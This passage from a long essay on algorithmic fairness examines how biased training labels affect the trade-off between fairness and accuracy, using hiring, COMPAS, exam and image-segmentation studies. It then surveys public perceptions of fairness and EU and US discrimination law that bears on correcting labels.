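The result was different for the COMPAS data in which the groups really had different rates. With little label bias, the fairness methods reduced accuracy even on the fair labels, and they improved it only once the added bias was large enough. The hiring example has a similar turning point at 40 qualified people in B, where copying and the best equal selection are equally accurate. Equal selection can do better only if B has more.

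In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues kept label bias at 20% and made positive cases from the protected group scarcer in the training data. Two of the fairness methods now favoured that group too much, for the reason that Favier and colleagues later gave. The classifier that used unlabelled people kept the selection rates almost equal and beat the ordinary classifier even on the biased labels. The inequality above still holds, because it applies only to the cases a model fits. The unlabelled people and the test data did not share the training data's skew, so the penalty added information that the training cases lacked.

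### Whether the result is circular

Wick and colleagues raise the objection that their own finding seems circular. They assume that the fair labels satisfy demographic parity, push the models towards demographic parity, and then find that the models match the fair labels better.

They answer that many fair models are inaccurate. Random guessing satisfies demographic parity too, and training on the biased labels pulls every classifier away from the fair ones. Their assumption therefore allows an improvement but doesn't guarantee it. For example, the model that adds 20 random people from B satisfies demographic parity but is less accurate than the copying model on both sets of labels.

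The answer shows that the result is not true by definition, but it still depends on the assumption about the groups, as the COMPAS data with unequal rates confirm. Wick and colleagues accept this dependence and leave it to practitioners to judge whether the groups are equal in a given case. They refute the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy, for which one counterexample is enough, but they do not say that earlier research on the trade-off was wrong.

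Later researchers built the fair labels in other ways. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) adds a causal account and changes the training data to approximate an imagined fair world. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) start from real data sets with little discrimination and add controlled amounts of label or selection bias. Each method still requires researchers to decide which labels are fair.

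### Exam results and biased guesses

A stronger test needs two labels for each person, neither of them simulated. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* explains that simulated labels are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. For that paper, Lenders and Calders made a data set from records of 856 school students, which include their sex, study time, alcohol consumption and whether they passed an exam. They primed people to be biased against boys, then showed them the students' details without the exam results and asked them to guess who had passed.

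Lenders and Calders (2022) treat the exam results as fair because every student, unlike a rejected job applicant, had the chance to show what they could do. In this respect the exam is like the work trial that would settle story 1.

Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses and scored them on both sets of labels, averaging the results over five divisions of the data into training and test sets. Fairer models were less accurate when scored on the guesses but more accurate when scored on the exam results. The methods that seemed to offer the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the exam results, so a developer who had only the guesses would have chosen the wrong method.

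*ProbLog4Fairness* reports a similar reversal with other methods, including massaging and separate cut-offs for each group. These seemed better than its own method when scored against the guesses, but its own method had the higher F1 score against the exam results. That method had an advantage, because its developers had used students with both a guess and an exam result to estimate how often the guessers were wrong about each sex.

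That estimate was uncertain because only 67 girls and 82 boys failed the exam, which left little evidence about how often guessers passed students who had failed. A program that assumed guessers never passed such students scored better than the full program. *ProbLog4Fairness* gives a formula for how many people a developer needs to estimate an error rate. By that formula, an estimate within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 184 people from the group who have the relevant fair label, and 82 boys give an estimate within only 15 points.

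The small number of failures also makes accuracy a weak measure here. About 83% of the students passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would be about 83% accurate and would treat boys and girls identically. Any method that predicts more passes for boys makes predictions closer to that model's, whether or not it correctly identifies which boys will pass.

The bias in these data came from real people, but Lenders and Calders induced it, so prejudice among teachers or employers might follow other patterns. Defrance and colleagues think that some bias probably remains in the exam results too, and *ProbLog4Fairness* leaves past unfairness in exam success out of its analysis. If poor teaching held some students back, the exam correctly records that they failed, as the firm's record does in story 2.

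*ProbLog4Fairness* also used photographs of celebrities in which labelling errors arose without any priming. Annotators had been inconsistent about whether a person's mouth was slightly open, and another team had cleaned up the labels. When tested on the cleaned labels, a network trained on them had an F1 score 10.18% higher than one trained on the originals. The errors were related to smiling, high cheekbones and blurry images. Correcting for all three achieved part of that gain without training on the cleaned labels, and worked much better than correcting for only one. The label is low-stakes, but the example shows that correcting for one attribute can leave errors related to others.

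### Changing the measure of error

Most developers have no second set of labels. In *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, presented at a symposium of the machine-learning conference ICML, Liou (2026) argues that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy comes partly from confusing recorded labels with what they are meant to measure. Liou proposes that training minimise a *corrected risk* instead of the observed risk, which is the error against the recorded labels. The corrected risk is the observed risk minus a correction term that a developer can calculate directly.

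A simple case shows how a correction of this kind can work. Suppose again that the firm records a random share $b$ of B's qualified applicants as unqualified and makes no other mistakes. For every recorded hire with given features, there are on average $b/(1-b)$ wrongly refused people with the same features. Within group B,

$$\text{true error} = \text{recorded error} - \frac{b}{1-b}\Big[P(Y=1,\ \hat{Y}=1) - P(Y=1,\ \hat{Y}=0)\Big]$$

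The correction lowers a model's error count for selecting the kinds of people the firm hired and raises it for rejecting them. In story 1, $b$ is 0.4, so the fraction is two thirds. Suppose the refusals were random and the features show who is qualified. A model that selects B's 50 qualified people makes 20 errors against the record, and the correction removes all 20. A model that rejects everyone in B makes 30 errors, and the correction adds 20, which gives the true total of 50.

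The developer usually does not know $b$, so Liou solves a minimax problem, choosing the model whose worst possible error is smallest. Suppose 100 applicants from B have the same features, the firm hired 45 of them, and the developer believes that $b$ is between 0 and 0.25. Then between 45 and 60 of them are qualified. Selecting them all produces at most 55 errors, whereas rejecting them all could produce 60, so the minimax choice is to select them. Ordinary training would reject them all because the firm hired fewer than half.

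The choice depends on the range the developer assumes for $b$. If the upper limit were 0.15, at most 53 of the 100 would be qualified, and the minimax choice would be to reject them all.

Liou assumes, as an explicit worldview, that people come from an ideal, unbiased distribution and that noise that depends on their group then corrupts their labels. These assumptions fit story 1 if refusals are random, but not if they depend on postcode, and they don't fit the unequal schooling in story 2.

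Liou tested the method on semi-synthetic data, which combine real and simulated elements. Compared with ordinary training, it improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased distribution. Like Wick and colleagues' experiments, these tests show that a correction can work when its assumptions about the bias are true, but not how often those assumptions are true of real records.

### When the measured gap shrinks and the true gap grows

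Wrong labels distort measurements of fairness as well as accuracy. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, studied models that mark which parts of an image belong to an object. Doctors use such models to outline tumours. The label for each image is a mask, an outline drawn by a person. The usual score is the area shared by the predicted and drawn masks, divided by the total area they cover.

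One experiment used 30,000 images of faces, leaving the men's masks unchanged and shrinking a chosen share of the women's masks. It then measured how much better the model did on men than on women, first against the altered masks and then against the original ones.

| Share of women's masks shrunk | Gap measured on the altered masks | Gap measured on the original masks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
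| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

An auditor with only the altered masks would think the model had become slightly fairer, although the true gap had tripled. A likely reason is that when most of the women's masks are too small, the model learns to draw small masks for women, which then agree with the labels. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect". Altered masks can also overstate the gap. When they enlarged half of the women's masks, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap only 1.7.

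They also compared remedies. One was a standard penalty for violating equalized odds, calculated on the altered labels. Another, their own method, learns how masks differ between the groups and then draws every mask in the style of the group with better labels. The table shows average scores and gaps measured on the better masks.

| Images and altered labels | Ordinary training | Equalized odds penalty | Parikh and colleagues' method |
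|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, half of women's masks shrunk | 93.1%, gap 5.5 | 93.0%, gap 5.7 | 96.8%, gap 0.5 |
| Cells, looser outlines for tinted images | 91.2%, gap 4.4 | 91.9%, gap 3.6 | 91.8%, gap 3.6 |
| Skin lesions, looser outlines for half of the images of darker skin | 81.7%, gap 19.6 | 79.8%, gap 13.9 | 85.8%, gap 6.7 |

Parikh and colleagues' method improved both accuracy and fairness in all three cases. The ordinary penalty did so only for the cells. For the skin lesions, it narrowed the gap but lowered the average score, so a trade-off can appear even on good labels if the method does not address the cause of the bias. Parikh and colleagues' method requires someone to know which group has the better labels, and if every group's labels are biased, it can reproduce that bias. The researchers created much of the label bias themselves.

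Scores that estimate a person's chances have a similar problem. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* proves that a model meeting a calibration test on biased labels must be miscalibrated for some groups on the true labels. Suppose a firm records 20% of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified but labels group A correctly. If a score of 48% is calibrated to the recorded labels, an applicant with that score has a 60% chance of being qualified in group B and a 48% chance in group A.

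### Cofone's argument that the trade-off is a myth

Cofone argues more generally that measured accuracy reflects only how well a model predicts its output variable, such as similarity to past hires, and not how well it predicts the target, such as being a good employee. If a fairness constraint makes a model select people who do not resemble past hires, the extra false positives may be people who would have been good employees.

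Cofone also uses research on model multiplicity, which shows that many models often have almost the same accuracy on the same labels. Some of these models treat disadvantaged groups better than others, so a developer may be able to make a model fairer with little or no loss of accuracy, even measured against the recorded labels. This is consistent with the inequality at the start of the section, under which the best fair model can be as accurate as the best model overall.

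According to Cofone, fairness necessarily reduces accuracy about the target only if three conditions hold together:

1. The definition of fairness does not include accuracy. Demographic parity meets this condition, but equalized odds and predictive parity do not.
2. The output variable closely tracks the target.
3. The output variable is not biased.

The first condition is too strict, because equalized odds can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the best available model misclassifies 10% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified people in A, but 20% of each in B because the features are less informative there. If no model can match A's results in B, the developer can equalise the error rates only by making the model worse for A. The same kind of loss occurs in Corbett-Davies and Goel's bail example, where a court has to use different risk cut-offs to equalise false positive rates.

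*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* helps explain why people disagree about this. It proves that, for models that are calibrated overall, the weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and imbalance in errors between groups is fixed. For yes-or-no outcomes, this sum is the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the positive cases and its share of the negative cases. Better prediction makes the sum smaller, so collecting more informative data can improve both accuracy and fairness. But a developer who cannot predict better has to move unfairness from one form to another or give up some accuracy.

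The second condition is also doubtful. Suppose a record gets each label wrong with probability $e$, below one half, regardless of the person's group or features. Then

$$\text{recorded error} = e + (1-2e)\times\text{true error}$$

When recorded labels are wrong at random, the model with the fewest errors on the record also has the fewest true errors. A fairness constraint that lowers measured accuracy therefore lowers true accuracy too, and by more than the record shows. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a true loss of 5 percentage points appears as a loss of 3. Only systematic errors in the labels can turn an apparent loss into a real gain.

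The third condition is therefore the important one, and biased labels do not guarantee that a constraint will help. Cofone concedes in a footnote that an adjustment can correct too little or too much. It can also move scores in the wrong direction. Cofone's main example is arrest, and most of the research Cofone cites finds that police arrest Black suspects more readily than white ones. Fogliato and colleagues' data on robbery and assault suggested the opposite, so a constraint that lowers Black defendants' scores could make predictions more accurate for some offences and less accurate for others.

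*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) applies the argument to COMPAS and concludes that fairness constraints do not necessarily make predictions of reoffending less accurate. This modest conclusion is right, but showing that the constraints make these predictions more accurate would require a list of who actually reoffended, which nobody has.

### Where a real cost remains

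The strongest reply to Cofone is that many recorded differences between groups are accurate. Cofone gives the example of melanoma, a skin cancer that is more common in people with light skin. A laboratory confirms each diagnosis by examining tissue under a microscope. If a model had to diagnose melanoma equally often in people with light and dark skin, it would miss cancers in the first group or send healthy people in the second for biopsies. Cofone considers such cases uncommon but does not say how many there are.

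*Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) argues from causal models that fairness and usefulness almost always conflict. It says researchers who find no conflict often study equalized odds or calibration, which, unlike demographic parity, a perfectly accurate model always satisfies. Some practical studies still find a negligible loss of accuracy, and the loss in the census result above was small, at 1.3 percentage points.

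*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) separates injustices that make data inaccurate from those that do not. Correcting the first kind should in principle make decisions both fairer and more useful. In practice, fairness and usefulness can still conflict, because the developer has to learn the correction from the same flawed data, or because the data contain little that predicts outcomes for one group. A bank might then do better to collect more information about some applicants than to impose a fairness constraint.

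Injustices of the second kind leave accurate records, as in story 2. The firm can decide that hiring 50 people from each group is worthwhile, but it has to train 20 of its recruits or accept worse work. Relabelling those 20 as qualified would raise the equal-selection model's measured accuracy from 90% to 100%, but it would not reduce the training they need or improve their work.

Many records contain both a real difference between groups and a false one added by bias, and the best model then removes only the false one. In simulations with both, *ProbLog4Fairness* kept the real difference and removed the added bias, whereas massaging and separate cut-offs forced the groups' rates to be equal. *ProbLog4Fairness* could separate the two because its developers gave it the correct error rate for the labels. Its accuracy was highest when the assumed rate matched the true one, 30%, and changed little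 when the assumption was slightly wrong. A firm that can estimate roughly how many qualified people it has refused can therefore correct its labels without treating the whole gap as an error.

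## Who decides what the correct outcome is

A firm can use work trials or audits to estimate how many qualified people it refused, but these can't settle whether that number should include applicants who would have been qualified after better schooling, so someone has to choose a standard. Saravanakumar would correct labels by a "socially acceptable" criterion, but doesn't say whether a developer should find out what a society accepts through a vote, a survey, a court ruling or the developer's own judgement.

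### When prejudice was the accepted view

Biased records are evidence of what people once considered correct. Suppose a firm refused to hire women as engineers in 1955, and most people approved. The firm's records then match that society's notion of the correct outcome. If the fair labels are whatever society accepts, the correction function for 1955 is $f_c(y) = y$, and the firm treated nobody unfairly.

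A defender of fair labels may reply that only present opinion matters. Let $f_t$ be the correction function that follows majority opinion in year $t$. On the 1955 records, $f_{1955}$ changes nothing, while $f_{2026}$ turns many refusals into acceptances. A developer building a model for use in 2026 has a practical reason to prefer $f_{2026}$, but we can't use majority opinion to show that it is more correct, since each function matches the majority of its own time. On this view, the old refusals would become correct again if opinion changed back, and people who campaigned for women engineers in 1955 were wrong about fairness until enough others agreed with them.

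The objection is weaker when the recorded decisions broke a standard people already accepted. In story 1, a critic can show that the 20 refusals were wrong using only the firm's own standard, the ability to do the job. Similarly, American law has protected workers aged 40 and over from age discrimination since 1967, so the country had already officially decided what was correct when employers in the audit study described earlier called older applicants back less often.

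Hiring records reflect the views of the people who had the power to decide. The women a firm refused to hire belonged to the same society, but its files don't include their opinions. Hiring data may therefore be poor evidence even of what most people thought. Some prejudices were popular, though, and criticising them requires a standard other than prevailing opinion.

### Principles, affected people and the law

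A moral principle could instead determine the correct outcome. If nobody should lose a job because of a trait that has no bearing on the work, the 1955 refusals were unfair whatever people thought of them. Appealing to a principle can explain how a whole society might be mistaken, but people who accept the same principle often apply it differently. For example, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's principle can support either equal hiring rates or equalized odds in story 2. If a developer alone chooses between those readings, they impose a contested moral view on applicants who never agreed to it.

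A compromise is to count only the opinions that people form under good conditions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review of public attitudes, describes an American study in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, even if they knew it was biased against a demographic group. Someone who did not know whether they would belong to A or B would have no such stake and good reason to reject a rule that refuses 20 qualified people from B. This makes opinion a better guide, but the standard then depends mostly on the conditions placed on the judgement and much less on how many people share it.

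Developers can also ask the people whom a decision affects, because they know things that the records omit and have to live with the result. *EARN Fairness* (2024) describes a process for explaining fairness tests to people without technical training and helping them negotiate a choice. Before negotiating, the 18 participants disagreed on which test to use, and even on whether to compare groups or individuals. Only one made equalized odds their first choice. Someone must also decide who counts as affected. Applicants from A and B, current employees and customers all have an interest in whom a firm hires, and the choice of participants may determine the answer.

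Law has an advantage over both approaches because legislatures and courts have procedures for making decisions that bind people who disagree. Their rules are public, and people can challenge or change them. But law has also required discrimination, as racial segregation laws did. It can settle which standard a firm must follow today, even if that standard is wrong.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

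Even when people agree on a rule, the labels they give depend on the question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. The researchers collected 2,000 images or short texts for each rule and had online workers label them in two ways:

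- In the factual version, workers did not see the rule. They recorded which of the three features were present, and the researchers counted an item as a violation if a worker found at least one.
- In the rule version, workers saw the rule and decided whether the item broke it. They then marked the features that justified their decision.

Twenty people judged each item in each version. The factual version produced more violations, although the rules depended only on the features and both versions should have produced the same labels. The share of workers who found a violation differed between versions by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Labels differed significantly between versions for 38% of the meals, and for 63% of the meals on which workers in the factual version had disagreed most. A third group, who learned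 what the factual questions were for but not the rule itself, still gave different labels from the workers who applied the rule.

Balagopalan and colleagues found that models trained on the factual labels also predicted more violations than the workers identified when judging directly. Training on these labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels.

A likely explanation is that people weigh mistakes differently in the two tasks. Wrongly calling a dog large only describes it badly, but wrongly saying that its owner broke a rule may harm the owner. In close cases, people who apply a rule seem to give others the benefit of the doubt.

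The same thing could happen if the hiring firm asked a panel to relabel its old applications. Suppose that 11 of 20 reviewers think an applicant lacked relevant experience, but only 8 think the firm should have refused the applicant. The same panel would then produce a negative majority label if the firm counts "lacked experience" as a refusal, and a positive one if it uses the reviewers' answers about refusal.

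Balagopalan and colleagues recommend direct judgements for models that will apply rules. Old hiring decisions are direct judgements, since managers assessed the applicants themselves, but people can give one group the benefit of the doubt more readily than another, and a model trained on their decisions would learn that too. The researchers therefore suggest collecting new judgements under conditions that limit bias, instead of copying historical decisions. They also expect such judgements to vary between cultures and over time, so the choice of judges matters.

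### Which tests lay people prefer

Most surveys ask people how a fair model should behave, not which label a particular person should have. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked 100 online workers about predicting crime and another 100 about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people with their race, gender and true outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory, and a program computed which fairness test best matched their choices over up to 20 questions.

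Demographic parity matched 80% of participants for crime and 73% for cancer. No other test matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants did not clearly fit any test. This is surprising because participants could see the true outcomes but mostly judged the algorithms without using them.

Participants may have believed that equal rates were fair, or they may have used the easiest comparison. To make the task easier, Srivastava and colleagues calculated the differences between groups for another 20 participants in each scenario. Demographic parity then matched the choices of 17 of 20 participants for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. In another survey, participants chose between algorithms that traded overall accuracy against equal accuracy for men and women. They gave overall accuracy more weight when mistakes could shorten someone's life than when an algorithm predicted the severity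 of flu. Of the participants, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of Americans.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) cites two other studies with different results. In one, people preferred equal true and false positive rates for predicting child maltreatment. In the other, they preferred equal false positive rates for bail. These rates depend on a label, unlike demographic parity.

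People also care about recorded outcomes when they divide money. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) described a lender with only $50,000 to give and two people who had each applied for a $50,000 loan. Participants rated three choices: an equal split, a split in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates, and giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate. Among 200 people who did not know the applicants' race, the proportional split scored higher than the equal one in every case.

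Saxena and colleagues then told 1,800 other people that one applicant was white and the other Black. The proportional split remained the most popular overall, but race affected how participants compared the other two choices.

| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Fairer of the other two, if the white applicant has the higher rate | Fairer of the other two, if the Black applicant has the higher rate |
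|---|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | Equal split | Equal split |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Equal split | No clear difference |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | No clear difference | Everything to the higher rate |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | No clear difference | Everything to the higher rate |

So participants were more willing to give everything to the better repayer when he was Black. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action. Participants gave weight to the recorded repayment rates but didn't treat them as the only thing that mattered.

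The reason for a difference between groups also seems to affect what people consider fair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about models that detect cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred a combined model with equal accuracy for both groups when models trained separately on each group were equally accurate, or when they had no information about the separate models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to consider it fairer to keep the difference. The paper's abstract and introduction contradict each other on whether unequal amounts of training data made people more or less willing to accept such a difference. The researchers recruited through a university's computer science department, student residences and data science groups, so the participants probably knew more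 about models than most people.

Lima and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, one about job interviews and the other about bail. Each participant read about an algorithm that treated similar people alike regardless of group, favoured historically marginalised groups, or favoured historically privileged groups. People across the political spectrum approved of equal treatment and disliked favouring the privileged, but they disagreed about favouring the marginalised. For job interviews, liberals supported and trusted the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups more than conservatives did. For bail, participants who were not white rated it as fairer than white participants did.

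Participants disagreed partly about facts about society. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women and other groups as marginalised, and someone who does not think a group is marginalised has little reason to compensate it. But some participants read an explanation of past and continuing discrimination before they rated the algorithms, and reading it made no significant difference to their ratings.

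These results give more support to correcting labels in story 1 than in story 2. In story 1, the 20 people the firm wrongly refused were as qualified as those it hired from A, and Lima and colleagues' participants widely agreed that similar people should have the same chance. In story 2, the firm would have to favour less qualified applicants because of their schooling, and views on favouring disadvantaged groups are much more divided.

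Even a unanimous survey would not prove that a standard of fairness is right. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that Srivastava and colleagues describe their work as a study of what people think, but treat people's views as a kind of ground truth about fairness. A survey in 1955 could have found strong support for rejecting women as engineers. Surveys are more useful for finding out whether people would accept a system and which parts of it need a public defence.

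### Questions of fact and value in language models

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness tests for language models often fail to separate questions of fact from questions that depend on values. For example, which groups are overrepresented in an occupation is a factual question, but whether employers should try harder to recruit an underrepresented group depends on values. Test designers who include the second kind of question need to state the values they assume.

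Wang and colleagues also object to the common idea that a fair model always treats groups alike. For example, an American employer may have to let a Muslim employee wear a hijab even if it bans baseball caps. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that a model that never distinguished between groups could have scored perfectly on 32 of them.

They therefore wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions, four about facts and four about values. In half of the questions in each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. Let $A$ be the number of questions in the first half that a model answers correctly, and $W$ the number in the second half where it wrongly distinguishes between the groups. The two scores are

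$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{A}{1000} \qquad\qquad \text{contextual awareness} = \frac{A}{A+W}$$

A model with 600 correct distinctions and 200 wrong ones scores 0.6 on the first and 0.75 on the second. Random guessing scores about one third on both.

In late 2024, Wang and colleagues tested ten models, all much weaker than today's. The two that did best on existing fairness benchmarks had nearly perfect scores there but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness, even on factual questions. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it when told to be fair. A firm makes a similar mistake if it relabels untrained applicants in story 2 as qualified, because it changes a fact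 to express a value.

Someone also has to decide the correct answers to the questions about values. One question is whether anyone should make a greater effort to increase the number of Black or white management analysts, and the benchmark counts "Black Americans" as the correct answer. Many of Lima and colleagues' participants might reject the reasoning behind that answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold other values, and let them choose which sets of questions to use.

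One of the factual sets is about American law. A model can be right that the law permits an employer to treat two groups differently, even if the law is unjust. The answers describe the law as it stood at the end of 2024.

### European law and the existing state of society

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, as *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains. *Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. The law allows few exceptions. *Indirect discrimination* means using an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation may defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

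A minimum height of 1.70 metres for police recruits is an example of indirect discrimination, because the rule is the same for everyone but excludes most women. Basing a new employee's pay on their previous salary may be another, because it carries the existing pay gap between men and women into the new job. The previous salaries are accurate, like the labels in story 2, but an employer may still need to justify using them.

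Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, use this body of law to classify fairness tests. A *bias preserving* test, such as equalized odds checked against recorded labels, takes the differences between groups in the training data as given and requires equal error rates measured against those data. A *bias transforming* test, such as demographic parity, requires equal decision rates, so it does not take those differences as given. According to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), Wachter and colleagues classed 13 of 20 tests from the literature as bias preserving and the other 7 as bias transforming.

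"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" argues that EU law aims at both *formal equality*, treating like cases alike, and *substantive equality*, changing society to give people a more equal starting point. The paper therefore recommends bias transforming tests. A firm that relies on a bias preserving test may reproduce a disadvantage that a court would regard as indirect discrimination unless the firm can justify it.

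Their main example is the algorithm that set school-leaving grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted grades to match each school's past results. A very good student at a school with poor results could receive a lower grade than they deserved, which disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. After a public outcry, the authorities raised grades in line with teachers' predictions. This removed the penalty for attending such a school but did nothing about the unequal education behind the schools' results. The penalty resembles the firm's error in story 1, and the unequal education resembles story 2.

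The classification shows what a test assumes, but it has two weaknesses. First, whether equalized odds preserves bias depends on the labels. In story 1, a model that matches the results of a work trial passes equalized odds against those results and also removes the firm's prejudice. Second, equal decision rates can hurt a disadvantaged group, as they would have in the hospital programme.

Bias transforming tests also require a moral choice. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) quotes Wachter and colleagues, who write that anyone who uses these tests has to decide openly which biases a system will have. This favours the tests if the alternative is to accept past decisions without discussion, but someone still has to make the decision and defend it.

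A law's aim also differs from what it requires in each case. Weerts and colleagues write that developers who ask what value of a fairness measure would satisfy EU law will usually be told that it depends. In *Beyond Incompatibility*, Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022) likewise write that the law generally forbids discrimination without preferring one test, and that courts often balance conflicting rights. If the hiring firm used its copying model, an applicant from B could point to selection rates of 50% and 30%, and the firm would have to justify the difference. It could hardly do so under story 1, because the model rejects people who can do the work. Under story 2, it could argue that the job requires skills applicants must already have, and a court might ask whether the firm could reasonably train people instead.

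The choice of comparison can hide a disadvantage. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) warns against comparing groups only among people who share a feature if that feature is a proxy for a protected attribute. Suppose the 20 people the firm wrongly refused are the only applicants from one postcode. An auditor who compares A and B within each postcode has nobody from A to compare with those 20. In the other postcodes, the firm hired 50 of 100 people from A and 30 of 80 from B, so the measured gap shrinks from 20 to 12.5 percentage points and leaves out every wrongful refusal.

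European law can also restrict the remedy. Direct discrimination does not require a bad motive, so a firm that uses group membership to correct decisions in B's favour may need a legal exception. EU law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, and Lima and colleagues think it might allow an algorithm that does this more readily than American law would. The main EU directives do not cover discrimination based on income or social background. If poor schooling held back applicants of every ethnic group, a correction based only on these directives could miss many of them.

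As Ceccon and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases likely to cause discrimination prohibited by EU law, but it doesn't define how. Providers therefore have to rely on non-discrimination law, which is applied case by case, to know which biases matter. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026). The bans on direct and indirect discrimination still apply.

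### American law and corrections by group

American employment law also has two main forms of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral practice that excludes one group disproportionately, without a sufficient business reason. A common warning sign is the four-fifths rule, which Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, relate to demographic parity. It compares the selection rates of two groups and flags a ratio below 80%. For the firm's copying model,

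$$\frac{\text{selection rate for B}}{\text{selection rate for A}} = \frac{30\%}{50\%} = 60\%$$

To reach 80%, the firm would have to select 40 people from B instead of 30. If it does this by giving B a lower cut-off, it may commit disparate treatment while trying to avoid disparate impact. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has also prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. If a court regarded the firm's model as an employment test, separate cut-offs would be illegal even if they made the predictions more accurate.

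In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered a city that had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam. White candidates had done better than Black candidates, and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The court ruled that discarding the results for this reason was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit.

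Changing the training labels is harder to classify. The finished model may never receive anyone's group, but the developer may have used group membership to decide which labels to change. Flipping 20 random refusals in group B changes people's labels because of their group, whereas changing the labels of 20 people who passed a work trial relies on evidence about each of them. That evidence would probably be easier to defend if the firm had offered the trial to refused applicants from both groups.

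A firm can avoid much of this conflict by replacing a bad label with a better one for everyone. The hospital algorithm's developers could switch the label from medical costs to a measure of health, which would direct more help to Black patients without treating Black and white patients differently. The firm could train its model on work trials instead of old hiring decisions. Replacing the label works in story 1 but not in story 2, where the gap in skills is real.

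Recent decisions have made it riskier to openly favour a group. Lima and colleagues think an algorithm that prioritises marginalised applicants would probably be illegal in the United States, given the Supreme Court's ruling against racial preferences in college admissions. Wang and colleagues also see a trend towards ignoring group differences, but argue that it does not necessarily prohibit every algorithm that takes groups into account.

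In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the main federal agency for employment discrimination, then moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

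However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. An applicant from B can still sue the firm over its copying model, but is less likely to get help from a federal agency. The order did not change the law on disparate treatment, so if the firm lowers the cut-off for B instead, an applicant from A can sue it on that ground.
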